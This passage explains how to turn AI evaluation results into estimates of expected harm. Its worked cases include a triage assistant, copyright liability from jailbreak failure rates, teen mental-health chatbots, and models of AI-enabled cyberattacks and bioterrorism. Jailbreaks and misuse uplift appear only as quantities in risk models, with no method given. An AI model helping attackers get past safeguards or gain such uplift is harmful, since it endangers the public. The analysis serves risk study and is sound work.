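Taseen and Ethier dropped half of the assumption. They assumed instead that patients without an alert get the care they would have received anyway. This matters because 69% of hospital stays by patients in their last year of life already included a recorded decision about resuscitation, which the study used as evidence of a discussion. If doctors acted on every alert, the four prediction models would raise that share by 5.4 to 10.7 percentage points. Once the analysis included the time spent on patients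 who were not near death, only two of the four models were better than usual care.

They still assumed that doctors act on every alert, which makes any alert look useful. Alerting doctors to a random 10% of patients would raise the share of patients near death with a recorded decision by about 3 points, because 31% had none. So for the weakest model, more than half of the apparent gain comes from prompting doctors at all, not from predicting who will die.

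### Systems that write free text

Decision curves suit a system that estimates one risk to guide one specified action. A chatbot that answers a question about chest pain may mention four conditions, recommend three actions and give no probability. A tester has to make several changes to apply the same reasoning to it.

The tester must first turn the text into actions, by recording what a reader who followed it would do. For some questions a short list is enough. The doctors in Bean and colleagues' trial of chatbots used a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The calculation then becomes

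Expected loss = Σ over true needs and actions of (share of cases with that need × probability of that action × loss from that action)

This ranks systems in the same order as net benefit when there are two needs and two actions. With five of each, there are 20 wrong pairings of need and action, and someone has to decide how bad each one is.

Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, offer a shortcut for outcomes with more than two categories. They tested models that grade dehydration in patients at a hospital in Bangladesh. Their method splits the grades into a series of yes-or-no questions, calculates net benefit for each as a share of the maximum possible, and averages the results, weighted by each question's importance. It also averages over the thresholds clinicians might have, so Millard and colleagues'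 warning about combining thresholds applies.

A five-point scale of urgency needs four such questions, starting with whether the patient needs any care. A chatbot that tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home gets all four wrong, while one that sends them to an urgent clinic instead of calling an ambulance might get only one wrong. The method therefore penalises worse mistakes more without needing 20 separate losses. For categories with no natural order, such as six possible diseases, it can instead compare each with a baseline category.

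When an answer recommends several things, the tester can treat each as a separate decision. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions one by one for Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark, so it already has the ratings needed for this. But adding up the results assumes that the actions don't affect each other, which isn't always true. Two drugs that are each a reasonable choice can be dangerous together, and an answer that wrongly suggests a harmless supplement may do no damage if it also says to go to hospital.

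A chatbot's threshold is also hidden. Its training and instructions determine how readily it sends people to hospital, and a user can't adjust the cut-off as a doctor can with a risk score. A tester could ask the chatbot for a probability, as Matsumoto and colleagues did, and check the calibration. A tester could also run it with several sets of instructions, from relaxed to cautious, and measure each version as a separate test. If the relaxed version behaved like test B and the cautious one like test A, the developer could offer the cautious version to people who live near a hospital and the relaxed one to people for whom a false alarm means a day's travel.

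## Decision trees and a full calculation with its uncertainty

Net benefit can show which of two tests leads to better decisions, but it doesn't give the number of people injured. When no trial has counted those injuries, clinical analysts estimate the number by tracing what happens to patients after the test, usually with a decision tree.

### Decision trees

A decision tree starts with a choice, such as whether to use a test, and branches into the events that could follow. The doctor picks the branch at a decision node, while each branch at a chance node has a probability. Every path ends in an outcome with a value. The branches at a node must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, as *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* explains, so the probabilities at each chance node add up to 1.

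*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, a 2026 paper, includes a decision tree for a young child who may have a urinary infection. The doctor makes two decisions: whether to take a urine sample with a catheter and whether to start antibiotics. The chance nodes cover whether the urine test is positive, whether the child has an infection and whether the bacteria resist the drug.

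Analysts solve a decision tree by working backwards from the outcomes. At each chance node, they multiply the value of each branch by its probability and add up the results. At each decision node, they keep the best branch. If the tree has only chance nodes and the outcomes are injuries, this calculation is the same as the formula for expected harm.

Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines*, work through a tree for cervical cancer screening in poorer countries. A clinic can look for precancerous changes with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV) or by eye, after applying acetic acid. In five studies that compared the two, the HPV test found 95% of women with precancerous changes and cleared 84% of those without. Visual inspection found 69% and cleared 87%. The tree assumes that 2% of a million women have such changes and that everyone who tests positive has surgery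 to remove the tissue. About 0.055% of the women whose changes are found and removed later get cancer, compared with 1.75% of those whose changes are missed. Applying these rates to both tests gives:

| Out of 1,000,000 women | HPV test | Visual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Precancerous changes found | 19,000 | 13,800 |
| Precancerous changes missed | 1,000 | 6,200 |
| Women without changes who test positive | 156,800 | 127,400 |
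| Later cervical cancers | 28 | 116 |

The HPV test prevents 88 more cancers, but 29,400 more women have unnecessary surgery, or about 330 for each extra cancer prevented. The surgery can cause heavy bleeding and premature births. The HPV test's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, and that uncertainty alone means the estimate of 28 cancers could be anywhere from 18 to 65.

### Quality-adjusted life years

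The analyst needs a common unit to weigh 330 operations against one cancer. Health economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. They give each state of health a utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, and multiply it by the number of years a person spends in that state. A stroke that lowers someone's utility from 0.9 to 0.6 for ten years is a loss of 3 QALYs, and a death that removes ten years at a utility of 0.9 is a loss of 9.

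Utilities usually come from questionnaires, most commonly the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Patients With Different Diseases* notes that the original version, with three possible answers to each question, could describe 243 states of health. A formula based on how people rate such states turns the answers into a utility. Some states score below zero because people consider them worse than death.

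Utilities are sometimes based on little data. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Accelerated and Standard Strategies for Renal Replacement Therapy Initiation*, a study of when to start dialysis, had questionnaires from only 50 of 98 available patients after a year, so it filled the gap with figures from other studies. According to *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners*, QALYs grew out of research on kidney failure in the 1970s and were not designed for decisions about a single patient. They are better suited to a calculation about a million users than to a decision about one of them.

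### Linking separate studies

The cervical cancer figures combine results from separate studies of the tests' accuracy, how well treatment worked, and what happens to women who go untreated. Analysts call this the linked-evidence approach.

*Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compared the guidance of agencies that assess medical technologies for national health systems. Seven had detailed guidance on tests, and all seven regard accuracy alone as insufficient. They all prefer direct evidence, typically from a trial that randomly assigns patients to different tests and tracks their health outcomes.

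Such trials are rare, and the agencies disagree about what to do without one. Four of them link evidence. Australia's agency writes out a chain of argument from accuracy to treatment to health, while England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) builds a numerical model. Germany's agency may commission a new study instead. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found no guidance on what to conclude when a trial and a linked estimate disagree.

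GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, treats a test's accuracy as a stand-in for what matters to patients. Schünemann and colleagues advise guideline panels to rate the certainty of each link between the two, and suggest that the overall certainty is that of the weakest link that matters to the decision. By this rule, if a developer measures an error rate on a million real conversations but guesses the harm per error, the estimate of expected harm is only as certain as the guess. A panel without time for a full model can instead read descriptions of typical cases. One panel did this to judge what a missed allergy would mean when considering a skin test for cow's milk allergy that would miss 264 in 1,000 children in a high-risk group.

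Linking fails when the cases that reach one step differ from those in the study that measured it. AI systems that highlight polyps during a colonoscopy may be an example. Removing polyps can prevent bowel cancer, and the American Gastroenterological Association's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) reports that these systems increased the detection rate for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, by 8%. For advanced adenomas and another worrying type of growth, the increase was only 2%. Most of the extra polyps were therefore probably less dangerous than the ones doctors already find, so an estimate that assumed they were equally dangerous would exaggerate the benefit.

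The guideline estimates 11 fewer cancers and 2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people, along with 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. It rates the evidence as very uncertain and makes no recommendation for or against. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, by a *BMJ* panel (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues), makes a weak recommendation against routine use. The panel's model suggested little or no effect on cancers or deaths over ten years. More studies of the same kind won't settle this. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of these systems, and the key outcomes were still detection rates and accuracy.

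### A triage assistant

Suppose a health service is considering an AI assistant that decides how urgently patients need care. It will handle a million consultations, of which 1% are emergencies. It misses 10% of the emergencies, and staff catch half of those misses in time. A tenth of the patients whose emergency nobody catches suffer serious harm that prompt care would have prevented. Without the assistant, staff would miss 15% of emergencies. Assume for now that the other rates would be the same.

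| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed at first | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Not caught in time | 500 | 750 |
| Serious harms | 50 | 75 |

The assistant is responsible for 50 serious harms in the sense that its misses lead to them, but using it prevents 25.

This calculation uses an average catch rate and an average harm rate, which can be badly misleading if they come from separate studies. Suppose half of the 1,000 misses are mild cases, with a 2% chance of serious harm if uncaught, and half are dangerous cases, with an 18% chance, so the average is still 10%. If staff catch 90% of the mild misses and 10% of the dangerous ones, they catch half overall, and 82 patients come to serious harm (1 mild case and 81 dangerous ones). If they catch 10% of the mild misses and 90% of the dangerous ones, they still catch half, but only 18 patients come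 to serious harm. An analyst who had only the averages would calculate 50 both times. To avoid this error, the analyst needs either separate rates for each kind of case or a harm rate measured only in misses that nobody caught.

### The cost of false alarms

So far, an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would look perfect. Suppose this one sends 5% of the 990,000 patients without an emergency to hospital, which is 49,500 people, while staff alone would send 2%, or 19,800. If a wasted trip costs a patient 0.001 QALYs (about nine hours of healthy life) and a serious harm costs 5 QALYs on average, the totals are:

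| QALYs lost | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | 250 | 375 |
| False alarms | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 395 |

The assistant still does better, by about 95 QALYs. It would lose that advantage if each wasted trip caused a loss of more than about 0.004 QALYs, or a day and a half of healthy life. That seems like a lot for a few hours in a waiting room, but it could be realistic for someone who catches an infection there or has an unnecessary operation.

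Including costs could also change the answer. If each wasted trip costs the health service £200, the extra 29,700 trips cost £5.9 million. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that NICE was willing to pay around £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Even at £30,000, the 95 QALYs are worth only £2.9 million. The assistant would be good value only if each serious harm it prevented also saved about £120,000 in care. That is possible, since severe disability can require decades of care, but the saving would need to be checked.

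### How uncertain the 50 is

The estimate of 50 serious harms depends on four rates: how common emergencies are, how often the assistant misses them, how often nobody catches the miss, and how often an uncaught miss does serious harm. Suppose each rate could be three times too high or three times too low. Using the lowest value for all four gives 0.6 serious harms, and using the highest gives 4,050. Either result would require all four estimates to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent.

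Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. Four errors of a factor of three therefore combine into a factor of 3^√4 = 9, so the plausible range is about 6 to 450. If the factor of three is a 95% range for each rate, the factor of nine is a 95% range for the result. The range would be wider if the errors shared a cause, for instance if several of the rates came from one hospital with unusually sick patients.

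Because the range is so lopsided, its median and mean are quite different, and expected harm is a mean. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 50, the mean is about 94. An analyst who multiplies four "best guesses" together may therefore get a reasonable median but underestimate the expected harm by almost half.

The square-root rule is a shortcut that allows impossible values here. If half the misses go uncaught, tripling that share gives 150%. Simulation avoids this by drawing a random value for each input from a distribution that allows only possible values, multiplying the values together, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the range, and the average of all the results is the expected harm. If the uncaught share instead varies symmetrically around 50% and stays below 100%, the expected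 harm falls from 94 to about 80.

Jackson and colleagues use simulation to estimate how many strokes a population would avoid if traffic pollution halved. They draw values for the current level of pollution, the share that comes from traffic and the effect of pollution on stroke risk. The policy would prevent between 118 and 806 of the 18,530 strokes a year.

### Why the comparison is firmer

The triage assistant could cause anywhere from 6 to 450 serious harms, but its comparison with the other option's 75 is less uncertain, because the two estimates share most of their inputs and these cancel out of the ratio. If emergencies are three times as common as expected, the assistant's figure rises to 150 and the other option's to 225, so the assistant still does two-thirds as much harm through missed emergencies. In a simulation, the analyst should use the same random draw of a shared input for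 both options. Drawing it separately for each would make the difference between them look far more uncertain than it is.

Only the two miss rates remain in the ratio. If they come from separate studies and each is uncertain by a factor of three, there is about a 30% chance that the assistant misses more emergencies than staff do. If the health service instead tests both on 1,000 emergencies each, and the assistant misses 100 while staff miss 150, the harm from the assistant's misses is between 53% and 85% of the harm from the staff's. The health service could then be confident that the assistant misses fewer emergencies, but would still have little idea how many injuries to expect.

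The number of harms the assistant prevents is less certain than the ratio. Even if we knew the two miss rates exactly, uncertainty in the other three inputs would leave the number of prevented harms anywhere from about 4 to 170.

The catch rate is the input most likely to differ between the two options. Staff may check a machine's advice less carefully than a colleague's. If they catch a quarter of the assistant's misses but half of their colleagues', both options lead to 75 serious harms.

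### What to measure next

One-way sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. Jackson and colleagues show the results in a tornado plot, which has a bar for each input, with longer bars for inputs that move the result more. For the 50 serious harms, such a plot would be almost useless, because each rate is uncertain by about the same factor. It is more helpful to ask which inputs could change the decision. The table uses the QALY totals, including false alarms, and leaves out money:

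| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | The assistant is worse if the rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that are emergencies | 1% | 0.33% to 3% | below 0.24% |
| Emergencies that the assistant misses | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | above 13.8% |
| Misses that nobody catches | 50% | 17% to 100% | below 12% |
| Uncaught misses that do serious harm | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | below 2.4% |

Only the assistant's miss rate could change the decision by itself, but changing one input at a time can miss combinations that also change it. If 0.4% of consultations are emergencies and 5% of uncaught misses do serious harm, both within their plausible ranges, the assistant is slightly worse.

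Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better a decision would be, on average, if someone measured an input first. Suppose the assistant's miss rate is equally likely to be 5%, 10% or 20%. Compared with not using it, the assistant would then gain 220, gain 95 or lose 155 QALYs per million consultations, respectively. The average is a gain of about 54, so a health service that had to decide today should use it. If a study revealed the miss rate first, the health service would reject the assistant in the 20% case, and the average gain would rise to about 105. Knowing the miss rate is therefore worth about 52 QALYs per million consultations.

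Jackson and colleagues call this the expected value of partial perfect information, the most that any study of that input could be worth. A real study is worth less because its information is imperfect. Here, testing the assistant on 200 emergencies would capture roughly 95% of the value, because a system that misses 20% of them would rarely look like one that misses 10%. Measuring how common emergencies are would be worth nothing by itself, since no plausible result would change the decision, although it would help a hospital plan its beds.

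*The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* gives a real example from a British programme to encourage healthy habits in new university students. Removing all uncertainty about whether to develop and run the programme was worth £39 per student, or £18.3 million for everyone starting university in a year. The two most valuable things to learn were how much the programme increased exercise and how many non-smokers would take up smoking without it. For the narrower decision of whether to roll it out, removing all uncertainty was worth only £1.71 per student. The value of a measurement depends on the decision it informs, so a developer and a hospital could reasonably want to measure different things about the same AI system.

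### A copyright bill from a benchmark score

Yu and colleagues, whose review of safety benchmarks proposes multiplying failure rates by prevalence and severity, carry one benchmark score all the way to a sum of money. They estimate how much a platform running GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, would owe each year for copyright violations:

| Factor | Estimate | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright requests that use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards) | 0.6% | 10^−2 |
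| Share of queries that use a jailbreak | about 1% | 10^−2 |
| Share of failures that lead to a lawsuit | about 0.2% | 10^−3 |
| Queries a year, from 1,000 daily users | 3.65 million | 10^6.5 |
| Damages | $31,591 | 10^4.5 |

The product is about $10,000 a year, or about $14,000 without rounding. Yu and colleagues present it as an illustration of the method, accurate at best to an order of magnitude.

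The damages figure is a problem even by that standard. To get $31,591, they averaged the logarithms of the awards in a set of US copyright cases and converted the result back into dollars. This gives a typical award, close to the median. They say they wanted typical conditions and not a worst case, but they call the result an expected liability, which requires the ordinary mean. A platform that faced many such lawsuits would on average pay the mean for each one, which is higher than the typical award because a few enormous awards account for much of the total.

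In the published range, awards two standard deviations below and above the middle are $345 and $2.9 million, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.98 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the awards are lognormal, the mean is about 13 times the median, or roughly $400,000. Using the mean instead of the median raises the annual liability from $10,000 to about $130,000.

The lognormal assumption could be wrong, but the underlying data also have a long tail. Brady, Germano and Sprigman (2024), who collected the awards, found a median of $5,874 per copyrighted work and a mean of $23,848, about four times as high. The law caps awards at $150,000 per work, but some cases involve many works, so total awards can be more uneven than awards per work. In one case, a jury found that 10,017 works had been infringed, which comes to $7.5 million even at the usual legal minimum of $750 each. If that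 case is among the 202 awards that Yu and colleagues used, it alone adds at least $37,000 to the mean, which is more than their whole estimate. The *Dataset of Statutory Damages Awards in U.S. Copyright Cases* (2025) is public and lists the total for each award, so anyone can average the totals without relying on the lognormal assumption.

Other parts of the calculation push the answer up. The 0.2% is the number of federal copyright lawsuits filed each year divided by the number of takedown notices. Owners send those notices after spotting a violation, but they will never see most chatbot failures because most conversations are private. The calculation also treats every lawsuit as though it ended in an award. Brady and colleagues found 277 awards on the merits in more than eleven years, about 24 a year, plus about 240 a year in cases the defendant didn't contest. Yu and colleagues count 3,944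 new lawsuits a year, so only about 7% seem to end in statutory damages. Some of the others will have ended in settlements, whose size is mostly unknown. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted all jailbreaks because they had no figure for the share that concern copyright.

These errors could easily cancel or outweigh the factor of 13, so the $10,000 figure may be close to the truth only by chance.

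### Teenagers in crisis

The other calculation compares chatbots that American teenagers use for mental-health advice. It starts from an estimate that 5.4 million of them have done so, then multiplies by how often they ask, each company's share of users and how common each problem is. Yu and colleagues also weight each scenario by severity and by how far the chatbot's reply falls short of good practice. They call the result the potential-harm burden. These are the figures for suicide attempts that result in injury:

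| Model | Share of users | Replies rated below "good" | Interactions a month | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

Yu and colleagues highlight that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's. The two models have the same failure rate, and the gap comes entirely from how many teenagers use each one. GPT-5.6 Sol has about 20 times as many interactions, but its burden per interaction is about a third lower (0.34 compared with 0.52). The burden per interaction can differ even when failure rates are equal because it depends on how far each reply falls short, while the failure rate only counts replies below a cut-off.

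A regulator could use the total to decide which chatbot to look at first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two. If all of GPT-5.6 Sol's users switched to Claude Sonnet 5 and each chatbot's burden per interaction stayed the same, those users' total burden would rise by about half, from 15,900 to about 24,000.

The difference per interaction may be noise, because a language model graded the replies and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of just 30 sampled items. Interactions should also be proportional to the share of users, but Gemini's row has roughly twice as many as its 10% share implies. If the share is right, Gemini's burden is at most about four times Claude Sonnet 5's, not the seven times the paper reports.

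Yu and colleagues say clearly that the burden is not a count of injured teenagers. It also isn't compared with what would have happened without the replies. If many of these teenagers would otherwise have told nobody, even a mediocre reply that includes a helpline number could be much better than nothing.

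## Converting dangerous-capability scores into risk

A medical AI system that scores higher on an exam makes fewer mistakes and so, other things being equal, does less harm. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, including things that would be dangerous if misused. For those dangerous capabilities, a higher score means more potential harm. For example, a system that does better on a test of hacking skills could help a criminal do more damage.

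The harm also depends on someone wanting to cause it, so the formula for expected harm needs different factors:

Expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × probability of success × harm per success

Safeguards, police and the target's own defences all lower the probability of success. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with what the same person could do with search engines, textbooks and older software.

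AI could affect all four factors, and because they are multiplied together, a modest increase in each can raise the expected loss substantially. Suppose 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised every factor by 50%, the loss would be about $51 million.

A capability evaluation bears most directly on the probability of success. The other factors depend more on how people react, and the worst kinds of misuse have few or no past events to learn from. Analysts therefore rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists.

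### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published a general method for this conversion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the four in the formula above, with the probability of success split into the stages of an attack.
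3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the value of each factor when attackers make little or no use of AI, based on incident reports and past cases.
4. **Pick an indicator for each factor.** So far, the indicators are benchmark scores.
5. **Ask experts about uplift.** They estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Simulate.** Random draws from the experts' ranges produce a range for the yearly loss.

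An outside expert reviews each baseline. To test whether this review would catch errors, the team altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They used the full procedure with human experts for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

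The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made up to 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and made a second set of estimates. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for this one scenario.

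In the simulation, each draw takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who thinks AI is very useful to criminals will probably give high answers throughout. Mixing one expert's answers with another's would average out such differences and make the total look more certain than it is.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

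### What the cyber models found

In the ransomware scenario, the experts expected losses to rise as AI improved, and their uncertainty rose too. Their estimates rose more steeply with scores on BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid people to find, than with scores on Cybench, which uses security competition puzzles.

Murray and colleagues call the reasons for this result "inconclusive", because the five tasks they chose from BountyBench may cover a wider range of difficulty. The result also reflects what experts believe, and only data on real attacks could show whether the more realistic benchmark predicts losses better.

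Both the language model and the human experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three quantities (people, attempts and harm), so if all three were 70% too low, the total would be about 37 times too low. In practice, the two estimates of total uplift differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The results for the eight scenarios without human experts could therefore be far too low.

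The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Since the baseline was skewed towards large losses, this would lower the average even if AI made no difference to attackers.

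Murray and colleagues do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. When SaferAI published the models, it had not yet checked them against real incidents. Cybercrime is common enough that such a check should be possible, but the records are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Even a crude test would be useful, since a model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses is wrong somewhere if the yearly figures barely move.

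### A model of deliberate epidemics

There is almost no data to check estimates of bioterrorism risk against. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. No such attack has ever happened. If we count 50 years without one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the annual risk of about 6%, which is too high to be very useful. Ten more years without an attack would do little to distinguish an annual risk of 0.15% from one of 1%, because the probability of such a decade is about 98.5% in the first case and 90% in the second.

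Righetti's model has six inputs: the number of people with the relevant background and resources, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. He estimated them from case studies, comparable events, surveys and interviews, then asked six subject experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates.

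The main scenario assumes that a trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who succeed at a key laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps with planning. It includes no new safeguards.

| Median estimates | Annual epidemic probability, without and with this AI | Deaths a year without it | Deaths a year with it (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% and 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
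| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% and 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% and 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

Righetti correctly emphasises that the reviewers' ranges mostly match his. But the *increase* due to AI, which matters most for a decision about AI, is 12,000 deaths a year in his estimate, 6,000 in the reviewers' and 2,000 in the experts'. The experts' figure is shaky because it is the gap between two medians from only six people. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards his.

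The 10-point improvement accounts for only part of the rise to 1.0%. If only that group's success rate changed, Righetti's central values would give an annual probability of about 0.5%. He also assumes that AI would help people with more or less training than that group, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the trial in the scenario would test neither.

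The model is especially sensitive to ability and willingness rising together. When Righetti raises only the graduates' success rate, to 10%, deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness to try, deaths stay below 33,000. When he makes both changes, deaths exceed 100,000.

### Medians presented as expected deaths

Righetti calls the 2,000 and 14,000 deaths "expected", which implies means, but they appear to be medians. His summary chart shows the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of his estimates, and he later gives the median as about 2,000.

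Multiplying the central value of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic by annual probabilities of 0.15% and 1.05% (the unrounded figure for the AI scenario) gives 3,750 and 26,250 deaths a year, nearly twice the published totals. The 2.5 million is probably a mean. If its stated range of 100,000 to 10 million is treated as the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 2.7 million and the median is 1 million. Using this median gives 1,500 and 10,500 deaths a year, which is closer to the published totals.

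As with the copyright awards, the mean number of deaths is well above the median. If total deaths are roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means of about 8,000 a year without the AI and 58,000 with it. The AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti values the loss of 12,000 lives at about $100 billion. At the same value per life, the loss of 50,000 would come to more than $400 billion.

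A government could therefore make the wrong decision. A safeguard that removed the whole increase for $200 billion a year would seem too expensive if the harm were $100 billion, but well worth buying if it were $400 billion. The lognormal shape is only an approximation, but averaging the simulation's output would give the expected harm directly.

### Estimating the steps or the total

SaferAI asks experts about each part of a scenario and uses a computer to multiply their estimates. One critic of this approach would instead describe the AI system to the experts in detail and ask how much damage they expect in a year. The critic's main reason is that attackers and defenders adapt. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on security and governments may intervene. AI can also help defenders find flaws in their own software before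 attackers do.

If AI doubles the probability of success in the invented example and nothing else changes, the loss rises from $10 million to $20 million. If the higher profits also attract twice as many criminals, the loss is $40 million. If companies respond by improving their defences until the success rate returns to its original level, and the number of criminals hasn't changed, the loss is $10 million again. The experts could agree that AI initially doubles the probability of success and still not know which of these totals is right.

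In SaferAI's models, defences stay the same as AI improves. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that the models also treat the number of attackers as independent of the probability of success, although success would probably attract more attackers. Righetti's assumption about willingness to try is a simple way to include that effect, but it is a guess.

In reply to the critic, SaferAI's modellers said that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. When experts disagree about a total, they may be imagining different attacks. Splitting the estimate also shows which factor drives the risk, so defenders know where to spend money. The modellers cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved the answers, though they accepted that this research might not apply to AI. They conceded that a single figure for attempts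 per attacker captures adaptation badly, but doubted that experts asked for the total would do better.

The critic answered that agreement on narrow questions is a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree about every step but not the total, they disagree about how to combine the steps, and using the organiser's own formula hides that disagreement. This objection seems right. The methodology paper similarly concedes that a detailed model inevitably misses some routes to harm that an expert's overall judgement might include.

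Righetti's survey combined the two approaches. Reviewers estimated each input, saw the total their inputs implied, and could then give a different total. Several did, but he found the model was a good approximation overall. This result is weak evidence for the step-by-step method, because people who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it. A better test would be to ask half the experts for the total first.

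Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the total directly, along with some of the steps. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

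Most of the experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 already matched a group of top virologists on such a test. If the test score were a good measure of danger, that would be a reason to move some way from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Whether it is a good measure depends on what people can do with the model's help.

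### Testing what people achieve

An uplift trial randomly gives some people access to AI and compares them with people who have only the usual tools. It directly measures how much AI access helps, which is one step between a benchmark score and expected harm, so researchers don't have to guess that step from the score.

On computer-based tasks, the uplift can be large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On one benchmark of long-form tasks, novices with model access did no better than the control group.

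The results were very different in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble a more dangerous procedure. All had internet access, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

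Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. An improvement of 10 points, as in Righetti's scenario, therefore looks unlikely for those models, though his scenario involves a different task and allows three months. (Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.)

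The AI group showed some signs of benefit. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, so a longer trial might have found a difference in completions. When the researchers pooled results from all tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The transcripts suggest why the benchmark scores did not carry over. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but on another they often gave wrong details that the novices could not easily spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, the models also did much better alone than when members of the public used them.

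The laboratory trial has two large gaps. Its models are now well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable. It also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help people with doctorates in laboratory biology. On Righetti's central values, that group accounts for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, although it makes up less than 0.1% of the people in his model.

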